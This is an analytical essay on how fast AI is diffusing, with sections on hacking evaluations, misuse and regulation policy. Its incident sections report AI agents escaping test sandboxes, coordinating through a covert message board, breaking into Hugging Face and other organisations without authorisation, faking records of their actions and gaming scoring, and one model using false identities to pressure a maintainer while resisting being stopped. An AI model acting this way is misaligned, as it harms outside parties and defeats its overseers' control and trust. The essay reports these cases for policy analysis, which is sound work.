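| Projects worked on | 150 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 130 |

Part of the fall between the first two rows may be because AI agents tend to write longer code than people do for the same purpose. It is harder to explain away the later falls, from an increase of 150 per cent in pull requests to 50 per cent in projects and 30 per cent in releases. The releases figure excludes agents that work alone, which cannot publish software themselves.

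The averages also weight every developer equally, regardless of output. Agents that work alongside people raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged 0.4 a week, and by 62 per cent among the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21. Weighting each quarter by its earlier output gives an overall gain of about 70 per cent, compared with the published average of 109 per cent.

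Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which output at each stage depends on what arrives from the stage before and on human effort. Their best-fitting values make the two strong complements. If the earlier stage produces m times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces this many times as much:

(0.75 × m^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The result cannot exceed about 1.59, however large m becomes. Over the five steps from lines of code to releases, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. The model's values come from data on autocomplete, which raised releases by 10 per cent, about as much as the model allows from faster code-writing. Agents that work alongside people added another 20 per cent, which suggests that they also help with later stages. These numbers are illustrative, because the model has only two adjustable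 values and assumes that every stage works alike.

There is no sign that people are using more software, although developers are releasing more of it. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month between 2023 and early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps received no more ratings in total over their first three months than earlier, smaller monthly groups did. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet. These figures also exclude software that companies write for themselves and improvements to existing apps.

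In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports Demirer's view that firms still use workflows designed before AI. Demirer suggests smaller teams, with more people assigned to merging, releasing and maintaining software. If he is right, firms could recover part of the lost gain, but only through the kind of reorganisation that slowed electrification.

The two studies suggest different reasons for the gain to grow over time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the effect rose from 1.51 times after three months of use to 1.99 times after nine, which looks like learning. Demirer and colleagues examined developers who all adopted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, within three weeks of its release. Their gain fell, levelled off and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete saw no such rise, and the model underlying that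 tool stayed the same. The evidence for better models is stronger than the evidence for learning, because better models arrived at He and colleagues' company just as staff were using AI more, and the study could not separate the two causes. A better model can help every existing user within weeks, while each new user needs time to learn.

### Many users, few hours

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that 39.4 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor use these figures in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay to argue that adoption is slower than popular accounts suggest.

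The first figure includes anyone who used AI at home or at work. Only 28 per cent of workers used it for their jobs, 24 per cent at least weekly and 11 per cent every day. Most of those who used it at work did so for only part of the day. If 24 per cent of workers each used AI for half an hour on three days of a 40-hour week, they would use it for 3.75 per cent of their own working time but less than 1 per cent of all working time. The published range for the share of all working time assisted by AI is 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. If AI makes assisted work 25 per cent more productive, the median in five randomised studies, it would have raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent.

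FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses a later version of the same survey, reports that the share of workers who had used AI in the past week rose from 28.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours with AI assistance rose from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent, and the share of hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent. Workers therefore saved about 0.39 hours per assisted hour at the start and 0.35 at the end. By their own reports, they saved more time overall because they used AI for more hours, and there is no sign that much better models saved more time in each hour. Workers may have started using AI for tasks where it helps less.

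FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) shows that the share of work hours saved rose from 1.62 to 2.16 per cent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. If workers had put all the extra time into equally productive work, this would have added about half a percentage point to growth in output per hour. That far exceeds Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.07 points a year, but is about a fifth of the 2.7 per cent productivity growth that Brynjolfsson reported for 2025.

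AI has still spread quickly by historical standards. Only 20 per cent of people used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC went on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spent on each technology. The objection is fair, and Bick and colleagues themselves found that the two spread at similar rates at work.

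Later data show that AI use varies widely among people in the same job. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers about the ten most important tasks in their occupation. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70 per cent in only one occupation in six and for no single task. Many people therefore do nearly the same work as AI users without using AI themselves. Workers who have learned to use AI for one task tend to use it for others, so use may spread to more tasks even if the technology does not change.

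Employers also seem to influence whether workers use AI. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent of workers whose employers encouraged AI used it, against 7 per cent of those who reported no encouragement. Some of that gap must arise because employers encourage AI where it is useful. But *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also found that management practices and encouragement were closely linked to adoption across Europe and the United States.

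Surveys of firms give lower figures than surveys of workers. In February 2024, 5.4 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The figure was low partly because employees used AI without any official decision. A later version of the Census question showed the share rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Surveys of workers also differ from one another. A Federal Reserve survey found that one worker in four used generative AI on the job in October 2025 (The Washington Times, 2026), while the survey behind Bick's figures had found 37 per cent in August. Trends within one survey are therefore more reliable than comparisons between surveys.

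### Revenue and profits

AI companies' sales have grown much faster than any of these measures. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). It had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026). Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a source cited in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026).

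Revenue is better evidence of uptake than a count of free accounts, because customers who keep paying presumably get something for their money. But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, and their output can grow much more slowly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

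OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales are a little over $100 billion a year, which would be about a third of 1 per cent of American output even if every customer were American. Revenue can multiply from a small base and barely affect national productivity unless customers gain much more than they pay, and the J-curve implies that measurable gains may come years after the spending. Some sales may not reflect outside demand. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) mentions circular financing deals among the leading companies, in which, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products.

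*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The effect may have grown at firms that already reported one, which this measure would miss, but there is no sign that the benefits are reaching many new firms.

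### Employment

National figures show little disruption to jobs. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites Derek Thompson's summary that growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages have risen even in some jobs that looked easy to automate. But national totals can hide losses in a small group, and the best-known evidence of such losses concerns young workers.

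*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of Americans. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. One explanation is that AI can replace a new graduate's textbook knowledge more easily than a senior colleague's experience. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 per cent but found no widespread displacement of workers.

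Critics point to other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, and advertisements for programming jobs were falling before ChatGPT appeared that November. The study compares workers within the same firm, which controls for shocks that affect all of a firm's staff equally, but not for a downturn that makes firms stop hiring juniors first. In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of AI use to official records in 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. Its data predate the spread of coding agents, so it cannot rule out more recent effects.

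Deciding which jobs are exposed to AI is also difficult. Researchers usually predict exposure from job descriptions or infer it from chatbot records. Bick and colleagues find that the predictions explain between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in actual use across occupations, depending on the method. Clerical jobs look highly exposed but use relatively little AI. Chatbot records are misleading because a conversation rarely reveals the user's occupation. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations count as editing documents, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 per cent of workers. These errors are systematic, so they can suggest an effect on jobs that does not exist, whereas random errors would normally hide a real one. If young clerical workers were losing jobs for another reason, a study that rated their jobs as highly exposed could wrongly blame AI.

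The payroll data are good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter jobs exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause. The decline also looks large for a technology that saves about 2 per cent of work hours. Even if AI is responsible, managers may be cutting junior posts because of what they expect it to do, so employment could fall well before output rises.

### Evidence against slow diffusion

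The share of work hours in which people use AI is a better test of slow diffusion than user numbers or revenue, which can both rise while most work stays the same. That share has grown by about half in a little under two years. If it began doubling every year, and each new model saved more time per assisted hour, there would be good reason to doubt the prediction that diffusion will take decades.

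In software, releases and use would have to start rising nearly as fast as the amount of code written, and AI would have to help as much with existing code as with new code. Outside software, late adopters would have to catch up quickly, and national productivity growth would have to stay well above its recent rate for several years, with the largest gains in the industries that use AI most.

Claude Code users' output jumped after the release of Opus 4.5, which is the nearest thing so far to evidence that a better model can raise output without any obvious reorganisation. But the jump was in commits, which increased much more than releases over the whole period that Demirer and colleagues studied. Claude Code roughly tripled its users' commits in that period and raised their releases by 29 per cent.

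## Incidents and misuse

AI's abilities have grown much faster than what firms produce with it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that risks, like benefits, arise mainly when people deploy AI, so a similar delay gives society time to respond to them. But criminals can deploy AI without anyone's approval, and in 2026 AI agents harmed outsiders while companies were still testing them.

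### Why slow adoption does not prevent misuse

A hospital that buys an AI system has to test it, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. A criminal can skip all of this and tolerate far more failure. No hospital could rely on a system that fails seven times in ten, but an attacker who runs the same system against ten equally vulnerable networks can expect to break into three. The unreliability that keeps AI agents out of many workplaces therefore does little to stop an attacker who can easily try again.

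Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, so their argument about misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. A program that finds flaws in software could help either side. If the software's owner runs it first and repairs the flaws, an attacker with the same program won't find them. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for testing open-source software.

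They also think the main defences against misuse must be outside the model. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish fraud from marketing, because only the attacker's own program contains the harmful plan. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against a fraudulent message no matter who or what wrote it. For biological weapons, they would put the checks on purchases of materials.

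Their theory of slow diffusion creates a problem for this argument. Most defenders are organisations, and if organisations are slow to adopt useful technology, they will probably be slow to adopt defences too. After a supplier fixes a flaw, for example, thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities still have to install the fix, often on old equipment they cannot easily switch off. Attackers could therefore have the advantage for years, even if AI eventually favours defenders.

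Restricting the models can also hinder defenders. When AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, it could not use the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The Trump administration had required limits on the American models' hacking abilities before they could be released. This is a single case, but it is what Narayanan and Kapoor had warned about.

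### Tests of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

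In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Ten attempts are too few for a fine comparison, because two models that each succeed 45 per cent of the time would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such tests. A second exercise, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of progress. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded.

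AISI cautions that these results do not show how the models would perform against defended company systems. Its simulated networks contain vulnerabilities, and a clumsy move that might alert a real security team carries little penalty. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that AISI is building harder exercises with active defences.

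The speed at which AI hacking abilities improve determines how long defenders have to prepare. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI also found that a recent open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the best restricted models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Limiting access to a dangerous new ability may therefore give defenders about half a year, and many organisations take longer to replace vulnerable software.

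Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. That is a reason for less alarm, but harm might also take the form of more ordinary crime. India's cybersecurity agency said in October 2026 that attackers were using freely available AI tools for financial gain, and that attacks which once took days now took hours, according to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026). Amazon has described a two-day campaign in which AI agents found and used a previously unknown software flaw against East Asian universities, and linked the operator to China with moderate confidence, according to Bureau of AI. These reports show that attackers benefit from AI. To show whether attackers or defenders benefit more, investigators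 would need to compare the number of successful attacks over time with the number that AI helped defenders prevent.

### A trial in biology

Making biological weapons requires physical work, so a model's knowledge is a limited guide to the danger it poses. Leading models now score far higher on AISI's biology questions than people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 38 per cent. But AISI notes that knowledge alone does not make a model as helpful in the laboratory as a trained researcher.

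In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a physical laboratory with help from language models or with only the internet. Their tasks resembled the steps needed to produce a virus. Four people in the language model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) completed the core series of tasks. With so few completions, the main comparison was unlikely to detect any but a very large effect.

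The researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But it does not rule out a moderate benefit, and it provides little evidence about newer models or attackers who already have training.

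Someone planning a biological attack still needs equipment, materials and practice, so suppliers can notice a suspicious purchase. A hacker, however, may need to buy only computing time. The balance between offence and defence therefore has to be judged separately for each field, and a reassuring result in biology does not apply to hacking.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’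 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, where it had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

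The agents turned a shared service for installing software into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks. In their recorded reasoning, however, they assumed that the scoring program would reject such answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how an agent had found its answer, so breaking into another company could not have improved the agents' scores.

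The agents took some private data and login credentials from Hugging Face. Over the following week, they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff did not notice anything until 19 July and connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI for much of the analysis because there was so much material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say any important removals are marked. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so claims about what would have prevented the attack come from OpenAI alone.

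### Poor security or systems exceeding their authority

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering and accountability would have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of rogue machines excuses OpenAI and makes its products look powerful.

Much of OpenAI's own account supports her. In late May, staff saw an agent using a message board and found that agents had reached the internet, but those who handled a related outage in July did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI also ran the tests without the protections it gives customers. It later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same kind of test. It was not running programs that monitor agents' written reasoning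 either. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it improved those monitors by studying this attack, so the ones it had in July might have done worse.

If the problem was neglect, making companies pay for damage to outsiders should help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also treats the attack as a familiar kind of failure, but is less hopeful about prevention. It takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems sometimes fail even under flawless management. It compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet in 1988. The worm prompted the United States to create its first computer emergency response team, but building a wider network of such teams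 took about 15 more years.

Other facts are harder to explain as a lapse in security. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but went ahead anyway, one of them after another agent posted a message telling it to go. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. The fakes were small tests, however, and Greenblatt (2026) says in his summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, so training may have strengthened the behaviour the sandbox was supposed to contain.

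Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. This is encouraging, but the attack still succeeded. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the episode a major warning shot and possibly the last.

The two explanations are compatible, because weak security explains how the agents got out and their training may explain why they tried. Better sandboxes and monitoring would probably have stopped this attack. But they would have to keep improving if each new model were better at finding flaws and no less inclined to exploit them.

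Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this. They mention an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing, and predict that in open-ended settings such agents will be more ineffective than dangerous. OpenAI uses the same game to explain the behaviour behind the July attack. Its agents were ineffective in that the attack did not raise their score, but they still broke into Hugging Face.

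### Incidents at other companies

Several other companies have since reported similar events, and the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists many of them. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September. Meta disclosed one break-in, and Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May.

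Some of these cases began with simple mistakes. Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers invented a company name for a test without realising that it matched a real web address. They had also left internet access on. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model tried to break into the real site.

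The clearest case of a model persisting in an attack came from a test by AISI, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to press a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. According to Anthropic, the model was very difficult to stop, even after it received a message that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. AISI, in what appears to be its own account of the same test, urges caution because the test's design partly explains the result and there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

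In October, agents from several AI providers were found to have entered Indian organisations' systems during tests and read personal and confidential data. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* says the agents used access that had been left exposed, and that none of the organisations had noticed. That month agents also probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that they reached no private data. An outside company was studying how agents respond to impossible tasks and, according to the Russian site AndreyEx, had repeatedly told them never to give up, which makes their persistence less surprising.

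These incidents cannot show how often models misbehave. Companies have mostly reported them voluntarily, often months later, and victims frequently did not know that anything had happened. The Australian public, for instance, learned 14 weeks afterwards that an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health statistics. The true number of incidents could be much higher, but they occurred across a very large number of runs, many of which placed models under unusual pressure.

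### Where the risk begins

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company has deployed an agent as soon as it lets the agent act. Under that definition, their claim holds, and the controls they favour also apply inside laboratories. But the claim then gives governments no reason to ignore development. A rule that took effect only when a product went on sale would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The first unauthorised message dates from a training run in May, so even rules that applied from the final tests onward would have started too late. For accidents of this kind, access to outside systems matters more than the date of release.

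The incidents also weaken their argument that an unreliable system will fail in less important work before anyone trusts it with more important work. At OpenAI, the test caused the harm. Testing later protected customers, because OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over unauthorised behaviour, but delaying a release does not protect outsiders whom a model can reach during the test.

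Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further evidence might show the risk is zero. Evidence from 2026 makes one part of the danger less speculative, because agents from several companies have obtained access that nobody gave them. There is much less evidence that agents can resist being stopped. After OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had misused, other agents restored the message board the same day, but OpenAI describes no agent that kept running after staff shut it down.

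## The argument over which policies to adopt under uncertainty

The incidents of 2026 showed that AI agents can cause harm while companies are still testing them, but they did not settle whether later systems could permanently escape human control. Governments have to choose a policy before anyone knows, because leaving AI alone is also a choice. In the last part of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a government should choose when experts disagree deeply, and conclude that it should build resilience and avoid restricting who can have powerful AI. Critics have disputed nearly every step of their argument.

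### Why experts may never agree

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the two camps will converge. People who fear catastrophe from AI have had an organised movement for years, and their opponents came together in 2024, largely to fight a California bill on AI safety. The camps also disagree about what counts as good evidence, so new findings may not settle the matter. A compromise would probably fail too, since a measure that protects against one danger can make the other worse. If governments let only a few closely watched companies hold powerful AI, a superintelligence might be easier to contain, but those companies would gain power over everyone else, one of the main dangers if AI is a normal technology. Publishing models for anyone to download would have the opposite effects.

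This pessimism about evidence seems at odds with their description of catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk that further research might show to be zero. Research could settle the question without persuading the people most committed to an answer. But many people who influence policy are not committed to either side, and some of them change their minds.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote in *Delegation and Destruction* that he had come to appreciate the dangers of AI better as he learned more about where it might lead. By mid-2026 he wanted to end the debate over whether the United States needs an AI regulator. He argues in Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* that supporters of regulation could not say clearly what harm it would prevent until Anthropic developed its Mythos model. Anthropic considered Mythos so good at breaking into computer systems that it offered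 the model to only a handful of organisations. Fukuyama thinks AI needs a specialised agency, and he considers it a mistake that Congress once put trucking under a commission designed for railways.

Fukuyama changed his position because of an observable harm, without anyone persuading him of a particular chance of extinction. Evidence could change policy even if the two camps keep their current views.

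### Probabilities and the powers of the state

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe would choose policies by expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability. In the simplest case, a policy is worth adopting if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the policy, r is the share of that risk the policy removes, L is the loss and C is the cost of the policy. Suppose the loss would be 1,000 times the cost and the policy would halve the risk. The policy is then worthwhile if p is above 0.2 per cent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should adopt it, and someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent should not.

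Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude because they have no foundation. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from the records of earlier drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. There are no similar past events or precise models for AI catastrophe, so a forecaster's number is a personal judgement. The other terms are uncertain too. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits lost to a restriction, and the reduction in risk, r, could be negative if limiting access to AI made catastrophe more likely. The size of the loss, L, depends on moral values. Someone who counts all the people who might have lived in the future can treat extinction as an almost infinite loss, which would justify nearly any policy with even the slightest chance of helping.

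The criticism is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but governments still have to judge how likely a danger is. A government that leaves compute uncapped because superintelligence seems far-fetched is acting on a low probability estimate, even if it never states one. Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast a median outcome, which, taken literally, implies an even chance of something more dramatic, though not necessarily superintelligence. When estimates of p vary so widely, it makes more sense to ask whether a policy passes the test at both the lowest and highest estimates.

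Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from political principle. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A law that requires developers to get licences therefore needs a stronger justification than a grant for research on defences. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that people with very different values can accept. Policies should also be robust, so that they remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

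The principle can also count against leaving companies alone. A company that builds a system it might lose control of exposes everyone to that danger, and they can reasonably reject its belief that the system is safe. Governments often restrict freedom because of contested predictions. For example, the American reviewer who held up approval of thalidomide had no proof that it would harm anyone.

The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, says the burden of proof belongs to those who think AI will be unlike any earlier technology. That seems right for a claim about history, but it does not mean a regulator must prove that a particular model is dangerous before stopping its release. Regulators do not have to prove that a new aircraft will crash before they stop it from flying.

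### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their account of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who compared it with three other ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution try to prevent harm in advance, and liability makes someone pay for it afterwards. Resilience means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups.

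| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labour markets |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research on risks, openness from developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation |
| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, incentives for defenders to use AI |
| Spreading AI and its oversight | Competition, open models, AI widely available for defence, several regulators instead of one |

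They expect the first three groups of policies to help whatever AI becomes. They admit that spreading AI might make a superintelligence harder to control, but still cautiously recommend spreading it, provided governments are ready to change course.

This last group of policies is a poor choice by their own standard of robustness, because it could do serious harm if their forecast is wrong. They make much the same complaint about nonproliferation. They prefer this group because they think AI is more likely to be normal, so the preference depends on the disputed forecast that robustness was supposed to make less important. The promise to change course helps only where a government can reverse what it has done, for example by merging two regulators, and a government cannot recall an open model from everyone who has downloaded it.

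Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection to nonproliferation is that enforcing it would become more intrusive every year, as training a capable model became cheaper and criminals ignored the licences. They also argue that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and products that all relied on one AI model could likewise share its flaws. If thieves copied a restricted model, a society that had counted on keeping it secret would have few other defences. If only a few companies could build the leading models, only their staff would have the access needed to study the dangers closely.

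These are strong reasons not to rely on nonproliferation alone. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that nonproliferation, with few exceptions, makes AI more dangerous in the long run. One of their examples is letting a chatbot read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious, which gives the system more access and authority. That may well be a bad idea, but it has little to do with how many people can obtain a model, and an export control on chips does not give any AI system new powers.

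Ohm agrees with much of their case but thinks they expect too much of resilience. He worries that AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful, and that research grants and early warning systems will not stop a small group of investors from profiting from harmful uses. Competition policy addresses part of this problem, but it could also make superintelligence harder to control, so it is among the hardest policies for the two camps to agree on.

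Some supporters of resilience make a case that doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. A paper from RAND argues that a country's gain from AI depends on how much of the benefit is left after accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing those risks well could become a national advantage. This argument might persuade governments that care more about competing with rivals than about safety.

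### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) admires the normal-technology essay but asks what follows if it is wrong. He notes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets", whereas AI that improved itself might give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. He thinks policy should depend on whether AI is normal. He can understand letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China if it is, and "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products because they are too dangerous if it is not. He concludes that AI is abnormal.

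Thompson does not specify the regulations, so Narayanan and Kapoor define extraordinary intervention in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of expected harm instead of demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

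Requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a powerful model is precautionary, but how precautionary depends on the grounds for refusal. A regulator that refuses a licence because a model did well on general tests is anticipating a harm that may never come, whereas one that refuses because the model broke into a simulated company network is responding to something testers saw.

A licence meant to prevent misuse burdens the developer for what criminals might do. The developer has less reason to complain if the licence is meant to prevent the model from attacking outsiders without instructions, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the developer is responsible for that behaviour.

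Whether the licence bypasses normal lawmaking depends on who creates it. A legislature could create one with published criteria and a right of appeal. In 2026, however, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic permission to supply its Mythos 5 models to a group of "trusted partners". Fukuyama complains that it was unclear who had final authority to make rules for AI, or on what basis.

The same kind of licence can therefore be mildly or highly extraordinary. The mild version resembles the approval that American law already requires for new medicines and, as a Lawfare article points out, new aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor put chip export controls and voluntary pre-release testing towards the modest end of their scale.

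The stronger objection to restrictions is that they would keep growing. A licence for new models achieves little if people can download similar ones, so the government would face pressure to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Opponents ask supporters to say in advance where the restrictions would stop. This is a fair request, and supporters could meet it with a law that delays a release for a fixed number of months and expires unless the legislature renews it.

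Narayanan and Kapoor also draw on the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and the executive branch later undid these restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The comparison supports their warning about overreach but is less helpful on timing, because encryption protects people even when criminals also have it, whereas a tool for finding software flaws favours whoever uses it first.

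### Irreversible harm and the value of delay

Someone can accept the whole critique of probability estimates and still favour precaution. A later government can relax rules that prove too strict and get the benefits of AI some years late, but no later government can correct the mistake if AI permanently escapes control. Anyone who considers that outcome credible therefore has reason to make sacrifices to keep the ability to correct mistakes, even without agreeing on the outcome's probability or treating the loss as infinite. Resilience cannot replace precaution here, because it depends on people being able to recover.

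Earlier false alarms about technology do not refute the argument. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian legislators that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong about their effects, but some were right. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, his example was nuclear weapons, which governments treat very differently from the internet.

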